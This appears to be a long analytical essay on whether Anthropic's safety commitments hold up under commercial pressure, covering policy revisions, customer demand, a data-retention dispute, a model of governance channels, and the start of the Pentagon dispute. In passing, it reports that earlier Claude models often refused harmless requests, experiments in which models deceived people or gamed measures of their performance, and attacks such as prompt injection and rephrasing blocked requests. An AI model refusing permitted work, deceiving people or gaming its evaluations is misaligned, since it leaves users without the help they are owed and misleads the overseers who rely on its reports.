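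Earlier changes also loosened Anthropic's rules just as they began to constrain the company. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It gave reasons for both changes and said the insiders were not important to the dangers in question. We would expect this timing from a company that doesn't want limits, but also from one that discovers how badly it wrote a rule when it first tries to follow it.

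Checking whether practice ever leads a company to tighten its rules is one way to tell these explanations apart. Anthropic did so in April 2026, when it let the trust demand outside reviews of its risk reports and veto the reviewers. The February rewrite had also introduced those reports, which must appear every three to six months and explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. These changes improve scrutiny, but none of them restores a point at which Anthropic must stop.

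A delay would make revisions more credible. For example, a company could commit to loosening its policy only for models it begins training at least six months after the change. It could still correct its mistakes, but it could not drop a rule to beat competitors with a model it was already training. Anthropic has moved slightly the other way. Its 2025 policy promised to publish changes before they took effect, while the 2026 version also allows publishing them the day they take effect.

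### Why the next promise may be vaguer

Suppose a developer thinks a firm promise would earn it trust worth $1 billion. It also sees a 30% chance that it will later need to withdraw the promise, which would cost it $4 billion through accusations of hypocrisy and lost staff. The expected cost of $1.2 billion exceeds the benefit, so the developer says nothing, or says something too vague to withdraw. Critics give every developer a reason to stay silent when they punish broken promises but ignore companies that never made any. Wagner and colleagues also found that wording a company's statements more abstractly could make it seem less hypocritical, so a public relations department would also recommend vague statements.

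Anthropic's new goals suggest what softer commitments can achieve. By April 2, five weeks after publishing its first list, the company had met two of them. It had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Goals met in five weeks were probably not very demanding, but Anthropic replaced the research goal with more detailed ones. It has also promised to try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it.

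Legislators can change this calculation by punishing companies that make no promises. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter, so the larger threat is an official finding that it broke its word. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this law and others, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Keeping two documents makes sense because the voluntary one covers things the law does not, but it also means that no regulator is likely to enforce the more ambitious promises.

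Even when a promise is legally enforceable, enforcement depends on its wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

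A stock market listing creates another legal risk, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A lawyer who takes that warning seriously will advise the company to replace "we will" with "we aim to".

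## Will business customers pay for safety?

A developer that avoids firm promises still has a reason to be careful if its customers will pay for safety. In *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a sales document from the time of its 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic tells customers that safety is worth paying for, promising "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". It also describes experiments in which models deceived people or gamed the measures of their own performance. It presents both behaviors as business risks because a model that behaves this way could mislead the company using it.

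The document also quotes customers. Don Permezel of nCino, which makes software for banks, says that one of his company's first questions to each provider was about its trust and security policy, and that Anthropic seemed ahead. A product manager at GitLab, a platform for programmers, praises Claude for avoiding unsafe or deceptive behaviour. Both also praised how well the model performed. Anthropic picked these customers, so their comments show that some buyers care about safety, but not how many.

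Anthropic gives investors a similar message on the cover of its prospectus, where it describes its legal structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated that businesses accounted for 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June. If business customers do pay more for safety, they could affect Anthropic's conduct more than its trustees do.

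### A bank and a games studio

Avner Shaked and John Sutton explained in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982) how a company can profit by selling a better product than its rival's. Suppose two suppliers sell equally capable AI agents. One supplier's agents make five serious mistakes a year for each customer. The other spends an extra $300,000 per customer on testing and monitoring, and its agents make only one.

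A bank loses $500,000 each time an agent makes a serious mistake, so four fewer mistakes a year are worth $2 million to it. A games studio loses only $5,000 per mistake, so the same improvement is worth $20,000. If the careful supplier charges $1 million more than its rival, the bank will buy from it and the studio will not. The careful supplier earns an extra $700,000 from the bank after paying for the testing. Its rival benefits too, because it no longer has to cut its price as low as it can to win the studio's business.

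This is the most favourable case for safety differentiation. With enough customers like the bank, the supplier would be just as careful without a safety mission.

### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone else

The bank has the same reason to pay for protection against data leaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to take control of a customer's agent.

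A safeguard that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon mostly benefits people other than the customer. Suppose it costs the supplier $100,000 per customer each year, and prevents an average of $1 million in harm to outsiders and $10,000 in harm to the customer. The safeguard is worth about ten times what it costs, but the customer will pay at most $10,000 a year for it. The supplier therefore loses at least $90,000 a year per customer on the safeguard, and a rival that leaves it out can charge less.

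The bank's managers would suffer in a pandemic like anyone else, but paying for one supplier's safeguard does little to protect them if an attacker can use a different model. Each buyer would prefer to let the others pay. Laws can change this by making suppliers or buyers liable for harm to outsiders, but then they are careful because of the liability.

Some safety work protects both customers and the public. A model that does not deceive its users is a better product for a bank, and it is also less likely to escape human control. Anthropic can therefore use money from customers who want dependable software to fund some of the research it considers most important. But the bank will stop paying for further improvement once deception is rare enough that its own losses are small. Someone worried about losing control of AI would want the research to continue well past that point.

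### What a buyer can check

Buyers also struggle to tell a careful supplier from one that merely claims to be careful. A trial will expose an agent that often misbehaves, but it can easily miss rare failures. Suppose one supplier's agent fails badly once in 10,000 tasks and another's once in 100,000. In a trial of 1,000 tasks, the worse agent has about a 90% chance of making no serious mistake and the better one has a 99% chance, so a buyer would probably see perfect records from both.

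The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that sellers of good products can be driven out of a market when buyers cannot judge quality. If the bank thinks only one in ten suppliers who claim to be careful is telling the truth, the claim is worth $200,000 to it instead of $2 million. That would not cover the careful supplier's extra cost of $300,000, so the supplier would stop being careful or leave the market.

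Protection for outsiders is even harder to check. A bank could test it only by trying to misuse the model, and it has little reason to do that. Buyers rely instead on signs such as audits, published research and a supplier's legal structure. Permezel asked about a policy, which he could read without knowing whether the company followed it.

A safety mission might help an AI developer win business customers. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that people prefer nonprofits when they cannot judge what they are paying for, because a nonprofit has no owners who can profit from cheating them. The investment website inter.capital similarly claims that Anthropic's public benefit status, Long-Term Benefit Trust and safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, but it offers no evidence. Hansmann's argument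 applies only weakly to Anthropic, which has shareholders who can profit if it skimps on safety. OpenAI is now also a public benefit corporation, so buyers cannot use legal form to tell the two apart.

### What buyers say, and who asked them

The best-known surveys of business customers come from investors in the companies they compare. In 2024, Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American managers responsible for IT. 46% cited "security and safety considerations" as a reason for moving to a new model, 44% cited price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities.

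This is the strongest survey evidence that safety attracts business customers, but managers worried about leaked customer records would have chosen the same category as managers worried about biological weapons, and the first group was surely far larger. Respondents could give several reasons, and the gaps between the answers are about as large as the sampling error. Menlo surveyed about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 and concluded that performance drove their choices. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier.

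Menlo's next survey, in late 2025, estimated that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business spending on language models. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 large companies for a report in early 2026 and found OpenAI well ahead. Both results can be true, because Menlo estimated shares of spending and Andreessen Horowitz counted companies using each supplier's models. Ramp, a corporate card company that tracks AI purchases in its customers' bills, is a more recent source with less of a stake in the results. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) gives Ramp's breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models.

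| Source | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, late 2025 | 495 American managers who make decisions about AI | Share of spending: Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% |
| Andreessen Horowitz, early 2026 | 100 large companies | Using in production: OpenAI 78%, Anthropic 44% |
| Ramp, July 2026 | Bills of 70,000 companies | Share of spending on Anthropic: Opus 4.8 28%, Fable 5 8% |

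None of these figures measures what customers would pay for safety. Market share comes least close, because a company can win customers for many reasons at once.

### Coding, price and the cloud

Programming explains much of Anthropic's success. Menlo, an Anthropic shareholder, estimated that Anthropic had 54% of the business market for AI coding in late 2025, against 21% for OpenAI. inter.capital gives nearly identical figures but attributes them to "independent enterprise survey data". People who use Claude Enterprise for work other than coding spend less than $75 a month on average (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A customer would need at least 112 such users to spend $100,000 a year, yet more than 11,900 customers spend that much. Most of the large bills probably come from programmers and from companies that build Claude into their own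 software.

Price matters too. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable generally available model in July 2026, but businesses spent more than three times as much on the older Opus 4.8. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes customers choosing cheaper alternatives. If many companies won't pay extra for the most capable model, they seem unlikely to pay much for safeguards that protect strangers.

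Claude's wide availability also helps Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their cloud services, so a company can often start using it under a contract it already has. For several years, Microsoft was the only one of the three to resell OpenAI's main models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, a focus that a company could have chosen without any interest in safety.

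Safety may still matter more than the surveys suggest. Suppose a bank rejects every supplier that fails its security review, then chooses the one of the remaining three whose model is best at programming. The bank would give performance as its reason, even though it would have rejected that supplier if its safeguards had been poor. This process gives suppliers a strong reason to meet the bank's minimum standard, but no reason to exceed it.

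### Sales lost to safeguards

Some safeguards drive customers away. When Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it admitted that earlier versions had often refused harmless requests, and it advertised fewer refusals as an improvement. A business that pays for a model to summarise a crime novel gets nothing if the model refuses. A supplier can also lose a customer over its limits on use, as Anthropic lost the Pentagon.

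The clearest test came from a rule about stored data. Many large companies had zero data retention agreements with Anthropic, which meant it did not keep their prompts or the model's replies. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring these customers to accept 30 days of storage to use its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker whose request is blocked can send hundreds of slightly different versions until one works, each of which might look innocent alone.

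The rule mostly protected outsiders, although it could also help a customer whose login details were stolen. Anthropic let its staff view a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked them to in writing, and it logged every viewing. Many customers objected anyway. Within days, Microsoft had temporarily barred its employees from using Fable 5, Okemwa (2026) reported in *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees*.

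In September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reported more restrictions. 李's Chinese summary, *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用*, gives the details. The chipmaker Nvidia limited Fable to less sensitive work, such as open-source software, and used its own models to monitor its supply chain. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton banned Fable from work involving the firm's own cybersecurity software. A large American utility abandoned a test of Fable on core power infrastructure because Anthropic would not promise permanent zero retention, but it kept using Anthropic's products in finance and human resources. Palantir stopped offering Fable to its customers and later gained access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with zero retention.

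These companies cared a great deal about protecting their own secrets, which is one kind of safety. Several stayed with Anthropic but gave it less work. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that usage-based charges made up 83% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so a wary customer could pay Anthropic less by sending sensitive work elsewhere, without cancelling its contract.

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much the rule cost. Mowshowitz lists it among the causes of a disappointing third quarter, along with strong competition from Astra, several unpopular Claude models and possibly the time of year. Revenue still grew by 45% in three months. Price is a likelier explanation than the rule for Fable's low share of spending in Ramp's data, because the rule affected only businesses with a zero-retention agreement, and most of Ramp's 70,000 customers probably never had one.

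### Twelve weeks later

According to *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), OpenAI promised in August 2026 zero data retention on its most capable models for eligible customers who build them into their own software. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for misuse across many requests and send OpenAI only a label for the type of activity. *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026) presents the announcement as an attempt to outdo Anthropic.

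News of Anthropic's own retreat leaked a day later. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published on September 1, announced that customers would be able to store the data in cloud systems they control while software checked it for misuse. More than 100 customers had helped develop the plan, so Anthropic must have been working on it before OpenAI's announcement, and the complaints alone may have been enough to change its mind.

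Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic had thus suspended data retention for these customers twelve weeks after introducing it, though the company had called this safeguard part of deploying the models responsibly. On November 23, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

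The final arrangement could be better than either company's starting point. It keeps the 30 days of records and may still catch attacks that OpenAI's ordinary zero retention would miss. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层* (2026), considers OpenAI's version entirely feasible but hard to verify. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* pointed out that, as of August, neither company had explained how its software would read data that its staff could not see, or published an independent audit. Keeping the records with the customer also works best when the customer is the victim, because a customer who is the attacker would hold the evidence against himself.

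The episode is some of the best evidence that Anthropic will do more for outsiders than its customers want. It is equally good evidence that customers can affect a safeguard they dislike. OpenAI was selling powerful models without such a rule, and Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike its own rule, and that it might lose business if other developers had nothing similar. A company without a safety mission might also have wanted the records, to catch thieves or defend itself in court, but it would probably have asked its largest customers first.

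### Racing to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition can make the whole industry safer. When it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to solve safety problems. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei described how this could work. One company adopts a better practice, people ask its rivals why they haven't, and the rivals copy it. The first company then loses its advantage, which Amodei counts as a success, and has to find something new to do better.

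The bank's supplier might not keep its profit from the $1 million premium. If its rival learns to offer an equally reliable agent at the same extra cost of $300,000, the two will compete for the bank and the premium will fall towards $300,000. The bank will be as safe as before and save up to $700,000 a year, all of which will come out of the original supplier's profit.

A purely commercial company that expects this may never develop the safer agent. If it has 100 customers like the bank, the improvement earns it $70 million a year until rivals catch up. Research costing $50 million pays for itself if rivals take two years, but not if they take six months, because the company would have earned only $35 million by then. A company with a safety mission might do the research anyway, because it wants its rivals to copy the result. The mission would then change conduct most in cases where rivals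 copy the result so quickly that the companies look the same a year later.

Safety frameworks partly fit this account. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But governments probably did more than customers to spread these frameworks. The British government had asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised frameworks at a second summit in Seoul the following May.

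When customers do drive competition, rivals copy whatever customers reward. In the summer of 2026, customers rewarded privacy. Competition first pushed Anthropic to loosen a safeguard that protected people outside the market, then pushed both Anthropic and OpenAI towards a way of combining privacy with monitoring. This was useful to outsiders because both companies still wanted to detect misuse. If OpenAI had cared only about winning Palantir's business, it could simply have offered zero retention.

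### What a mission adds where safety pays

The more convincing the business case for safety, the less a company needs a mission to pursue it. Any sensible supplier will reduce its agents' mistakes if a bank will pay $1 million for the improvement. 李 reports that Microsoft, which was not founded to make AI safe, has been offering at least one large customer an AI system that runs entirely on private servers. By definition, a mission effect excludes safety that a purely commercial company would have supplied at the same time.

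A safety mission could still affect when a company starts safety research. Anthropic was studying how models deceive people before many businesses let AI agents act on their systems. If such research takes three years to improve a product, a company that starts early out of worry will have results when customers begin to ask for them, while one that waits for customers to ask will be three years late. That delay could matter a great deal in a field that moves this fast. But a commercial rival with good foresight could start early too. Anthropic also claims in its sales document that its research leads to fewer failures, but it doesn't measure the effect there.

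It is even harder to say whether the mission led Anthropic to concentrate on business customers. A company that cares about safety may prefer businesses that want predictable software to consumers it has to keep entertained. But Anthropic also had a good reason to look beyond consumers because it released its first chatbot to the public after ChatGPT was already widely known.

Customers can influence the mission in return. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that people who are rewarded for one part of their job tend to neglect the unrewarded parts. Suppose a safety team has 20 engineers, and moving five of them from biological misuse to prompt injection would win a $50 million contract. The customer would be better protected against prompt injection, but everyone else would be slightly less protected against biological misuse. The company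 would still employ 20 safety engineers and could truthfully say that its spending on safety had not fallen.

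## Which channels should last when commercial pressure rises?

A safety mission can restrain a company through four channels: employees who might resign, trustees, public promises and customers who pay for safety. Each may fail once a rival launches a better product. A channel's durability is how far it keeps affecting decisions as commercial pressure rises. A simple model, using invented numbers for illustration, can put all four channels on the same scale.

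### One more month of testing

Suppose a developer with $1 billion in annual revenue is deciding whether to test a model for an extra month before releasing it. The month costs C in lost profit. On the other side, customers who value a safer product bring in extra profit of D. The developer avoids staffing costs of S, because nobody resigns in protest. It also avoids a reputational loss of L, because it had promised to run the test. It runs the test voluntarily if

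D + S + L > C

If these benefits fall short, a mission guardian with authority over the release may still insist on the test. Leaders or investors who want the release can then try to remove the guardian or rewrite her powers. Let K be what that would cost them in votes, legal fees and public anger. As a first approximation, the guardian prevails if

K > C

In a quiet market, taking a month for the test costs the developer $40 million. Running it keeps safety-minded customers worth $25 million, and avoids losing $15 million on replacing ten researchers and $10 million on a broken promise. These benefits total $50 million, so the developer runs the test voluntarily. Then a rival launches a strong product, and the month costs $120 million. The developer now runs the test only if the guardian insists, and she would prevail because removing her would cost $200 million.

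If the company grows tenfold, a delay holds up ten times as many sales, so C rises tenfold. L also rises tenfold, because more people rely on the promise. D rises only eightfold, because some of the new customers care less about safety. S rises fourfold, because the number of people whose resignation would hurt the company grows more slowly than sales. K only triples. A public fight does more damage at a bigger company, but amending a charter takes the same share of the votes at any size.

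| $ million | Small, quiet market | Small, strong rival | Large, quiet market | Large, strong rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay (C) | 40 | 120 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Customers (D) | 25 | 25 | 200 | 200 |
| Staff (S) | 15 | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| Reputation (L) | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| D + S + L | 50 | 50 | 360 | 360 |
| Cost of removing the guardian (K) | 200 | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Result | Runs the test willingly | Runs it if the guardian insists | Runs it if the guardian insists | Drops the test |

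The company has the same mission in every column. Growth alone explains why it stops running the test willingly and a guardian has to impose it. Growth also leaves her too weak to impose the test when a rival is strong. These results depend on S and K growing more slowly than C. If every term grew tenfold, the results would stay the same as before the growth.

Growth on this scale could happen quickly. If a company kept growing by 45% a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, its revenue would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

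### Leaders who care about the harm

So far the model's leaders care only about money. Hart and Zingales, who introduced the idea of amoral drift, also consider owners with a conscience. Such an owner gives up profit to prevent harm if

λ > C / d

Here d is the damage an owner prevents, in dollars, and λ is the weight she gives a dollar of damage to strangers relative to a dollar of profit. In one of the paper's examples, a company can earn $150 and cause $60 of pollution, or earn $100 and cause none. The clean choice gives up $50 to prevent $60 of damage, so an owner makes it only if her λ is above five-sixths.

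Leaving the other benefits aside, a leader with a λ of one half would accept a delay that costs $400 million if it prevented more than $800 million in expected harm. If the delay costs $1.2 billion, it has to prevent more than $2.4 billion in expected harm. Rising pressure should therefore make a conscientious leader give way on smaller dangers before catastrophic ones. More capable models may also be more dangerous, in which case d rises along with C.

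A race can also lower d. If a careless rival will release an equally dangerous model next week, waiting prevents little harm. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do bad things that others would do anyway, and leave the question open.

Hart and Zingales also show that fiercer competition does not always make good conduct more expensive. Suppose a factory can make 100 million units carefully for $8 each or carelessly for $5 each. At a price of $12, being careful costs it $300 million in profit. If competition pushes the price down to $6, a careful owner would close rather than sell at a loss, but she would give up only the $100 million that a careless factory would earn. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that managers who want to keep their jobs may see this choice differently. AI developers face price cuts too, but a race for a lasting lead increases what they lose by waiting.

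### Running short of cash

Some companies cut safety spending because they lack money, even if that spending would pay off in the long run. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that injury rates rose with debt and after unexpected falls in cash flow, and fell after unexpected gains. Companies with more injuries were also worth substantially less, so some of these cuts may have hurt the owners too.

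Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards should ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic could probably afford one. Mowshowitz calculates from its October prospectus that it had $131 billion on hand, while 90 days of its computing and infrastructure commitments come to about $17 billion at the coming year's rate. The pressure on Anthropic comes mainly from what it could gain by not waiting. OpenAI may face both that pressure and a need for money, if an analyst was right to say in June that it had few other places to find capital.

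### How belief in the mission thins out

Sorting enters the model through S and through the λ of the people a company promotes. Both should weaken gradually as the company hires. In *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll (2021) model how hiring, turnover and socialization, in which newcomers pick up their colleagues' values, shape culture. They find that who joins and who leaves is central to this process.

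In the earlier example, rapid hiring cut the believers' share of a company's staff from 60% to 40%. If the company then won over a fifth of the others, the share would recover to 52%. Socialization can repair some of the dilution, but it takes time, and a company that grows tenfold in a year and a half has little time for it.

Wealth should also make staff more likely to leave. Bernstein found that inventors were about 18% more likely to leave companies that went public (Stanford GSB, 2013). *Going Entrepreneurial?* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2016) used American census data and found that a listing led employees to leave for start-ups but did not change departures to established firms. A newly listed AI developer may therefore have more reason to worry about staff starting their own companies than about Google recruiting them.

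Neither finding shows whether the believers leave first. If a listing mainly allows people who joined for the money to leave, believers could become a larger proportion of the staff, which would count against the prediction that wealth erodes sorting. A company could find out by surveying staff anonymously on whether they would support a month's delay that cut the value of their shares by 5%. If the company had grown severalfold and its newcomers answered as its early employees once did, the prediction of gradual dilution would also be wrong.

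Sorting can also fail within a week. If only five people understand a dangerous capability well enough to argue for a delay, and they resign together, nobody left at the company can make that argument. The company also no longer faces their threat to leave, so S is smaller at the next decision. We should doubt this prediction if a team's leaders left together and the remaining evaluators still stopped releases as readily as before.

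### Guardians who hold until they don't

Governance should look stable for longer than sorting, then fail faster. According to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Ben & Jerry's independent directors and Unilever settled their conflicts privately for about two decades. Someone studying the arrangement in 2020 would have had good reason to call it durable. The private settlements ended with the boycott announcement of July 2021. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight that followed, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and by the end of 2022 it had overridden the directors.

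Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians can override investors and the mission conflicts sharply with investors' interests. Two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, had public crises. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often such arrangements fail, but the two crises fit a threshold better than a slow decline. Foundations or trusts control other companies, such as Novo Nordisk and Hershey, without similar trouble. Fried and Reiter attribute this to missions that are closely aligned with investors' interests, so these companies provide little evidence about what happens when C is high.

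Opponents may also remove a guardian over a series of small decisions. Suppose she regularly orders tests that cost the large developer $100 million a year. A $600 million fight to remove her would cost more than any single year's tests, but winning it would save the cost of all later tests too. At a 10% discount rate, $100 million a year is worth $1 billion today. A guardian who understands this may use her authority only in the worst cases, and outsiders then cannot easily tell whether she is satisfied with the developer's conduct or afraid of being removed.

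K also depends on who will defend the guardian. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can enforce the agreement behind Anthropic's trust only if they hold 10% of a defined group of voting shares for at least a year and throughout the lawsuit. A stake that size would probably be worth tens of billions of dollars. Voting trustees, the company and the founders' entity can enforce the agreement separately. At OpenAI, two attorneys general can defend the guardian without owning shares, which should make her harder to remove if the attorneys general are paying attention.

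The threshold prediction would be wrong if a guardian kept her powers while repeatedly ordering delays that hurt the developer far more than removing her would. It would also be wrong if her influence faded steadily, as more of her requests were refused each year without any confrontation or change to the rules. Outsiders would need a record of her requests to tell fading influence from restraint on her part.

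### Promises that outsiders can check

Concern for its reputation helps hold a developer to a promise only if someone would notice the promise being broken, so it will probably protect specific, visible promises but not hidden work. Using injury records from American workplaces, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found in *Earnings expectations and employee safety* that companies whose profits met or just beat analysts' forecasts had significantly more injuries and illnesses than companies that missed or comfortably beat them. The companies that met or just beat forecasts had also increased workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the researchers' own summary, notes that eBay's share price fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent.

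Investors learn of a missed forecast the day it is announced, but they may never learn that a supervisor skipped a safety check. So an AI developer close to missing a forecast is probably more likely to shorten an evaluator's investigation than to cancel a safety report it promised to publish.

Public scrutiny can also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, especially where internal governance was weak or few workers belonged to unions. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts took part. This suggests that a stock market listing can sometimes make a company more careful. But the effect may be weaker for AI developers, because nobody can measure how well a model was tested as simply as analysts can count injuries.

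AI companies often disclose too little for outsiders to judge whether they keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made in 2023, using only what the companies disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 53%. A low score could mean that a company broke its promises or that it kept them without publishing the evidence. If outsiders can't tell which, a company gets little credit for keeping its promises and has little to lose by quietly dropping them.

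If auditors or former employees found that companies under pressure kept their hidden promises as reliably as their visible ones, reputation could not explain it, and the staff or a guardian would probably be the reason. The prediction would also fail if companies openly broke specific promises as often as they cut corners in private.

### Customers and a better rival

Customer demand is the channel most likely to keep up with growth, because a company that sells to ten times as many banks earns roughly ten times as much from their demand for reliable software. Safety differentiation should therefore outlast the other channels in an expanding market, as long as new customers value reliability as much as existing ones do.

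A sudden gap in capability is more dangerous to it. The bank described earlier would pay up to $2 million a year extra for an agent that makes four fewer serious mistakes. If a careless rival's agent starts doing $3 million more work a year, the bank will switch unless the careful supplier charges at least $1 million less than the rival, even though the bank cares about mistakes as much as before. A supplier that had charged $1 million more would have to cut its price by at least $2 million a year to keep the bank, and might decide to spend its testing money on catching up.

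Even while it lasts, this channel covers only harms that buyers expect to suffer themselves. The prediction would be wrong if many customers knowingly paid extra to protect strangers when no law or liability gave them a reason to. It would also be wrong if developers let their products become less reliable while buyers still paid well for reliability and no rival had pulled ahead. The prediction can still hold if a developer keeps an unpopular safeguard for outsiders, but something other than customers must be sustaining that safeguard.

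### How the channels prop each other up

The test K > C was too hard on the guardian. Suppose the large developer's delay costs $900 million. Its investors could remove her for $600 million, which looks worth doing. But once they dropped the test, the company would also lose the $360 million in customers, staff and reputation. Their gain is really $540 million, so they should leave her alone. If the people who want her gone bear all these losses, she prevails when

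K + D + S + L > C

Customers, staff and reputation were together too weak to save the test, and so was the guardian, but they can save it in combination.

Staff can also make promises more binding by exposing breaches. Suppose 20 employees know that a company skipped a promised test, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling someone outside. There is then a 64% chance that the public finds out. If 15 of the 20 had left before the test was skipped, and their replacements didn't know about it, the chance would be 23%. In the promise-keeping model, this drop would sharply reduce the expected penalty for cheating.

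Cohn, Guo and Wang found that companies with poor safety records received more COVID-related complaints from employee whistleblowers in 2020 and had lower stock returns. The complaints may not have caused the lower returns, because infections also disrupted production.

If a trust chooses most of the board, investors cannot vote out the chief executive for delaying a release. This gives staff a better reason to object, because the chief executive can agree with them without fear of being removed by investors.

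### How they fail together

Staff can also turn against the guardian, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's profits "superstakeholders". It notes that outside investors considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero during the crisis.

In the model, S becomes negative. If staff in the earlier example will leave unless the release goes ahead, and losing them would cost the company $300 million, the left side of the condition for the $900 million delay falls from $960 million to $600 million, and the guardian loses. The shares that helped the company keep its safety researchers now give everyone else a reason to oppose her.

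A strong rival can damage every channel at once. Its launch raises C, draws away customers and makes employees worry about their shares. Leaders who doubt the company will survive care less about its future reputation, and investors who disagreed about the guardian may unite against her.

So the four channels are not independent safeguards. If each had a 30% chance of failing in a given year and the failures were unrelated, all four would fail together in fewer than one year in 100. But if there is a 20% chance each year of a launch that overwhelms them all, they will fail together in at least one year in five on average.

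Milder pressure should make a company less careful unevenly, because the channels cover different conduct.

| Channel | What sustains it | What breaks it | Conduct it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Hiring for the mission, and time for newcomers to absorb it | Rapid growth, worry about share values, or key people leaving together | Daily work, such as how hard evaluators look for problems |
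| Governance constraint | A guardian who will insist and is expensive to remove | Decisions that cost more than removing her or rewriting her powers | Major decisions that reach her, such as releases |
| Reputational commitment cost | Specific promises, visible breaches and people able to punish them | Secrecy, or a gain larger than the penalty | Published promises that outsiders can check |
| Safety differentiation | Buyers who suffer from failures and can compare suppliers | A much more capable or cheaper rival | Harms to customers |

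## What did Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon show about these channels?

In February 2026 the US government told Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of Claude within three days or face penalties that the company later said could cost it billions of dollars. Anthropic kept the limits. The lawsuits that followed made many of both sides' emails public, so outsiders know more than usual about how the company made this decision.

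### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), an order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, puts its value at "up to $200 million". The Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking. It could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

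That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December until March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, emailed each other arguments and draft clauses. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

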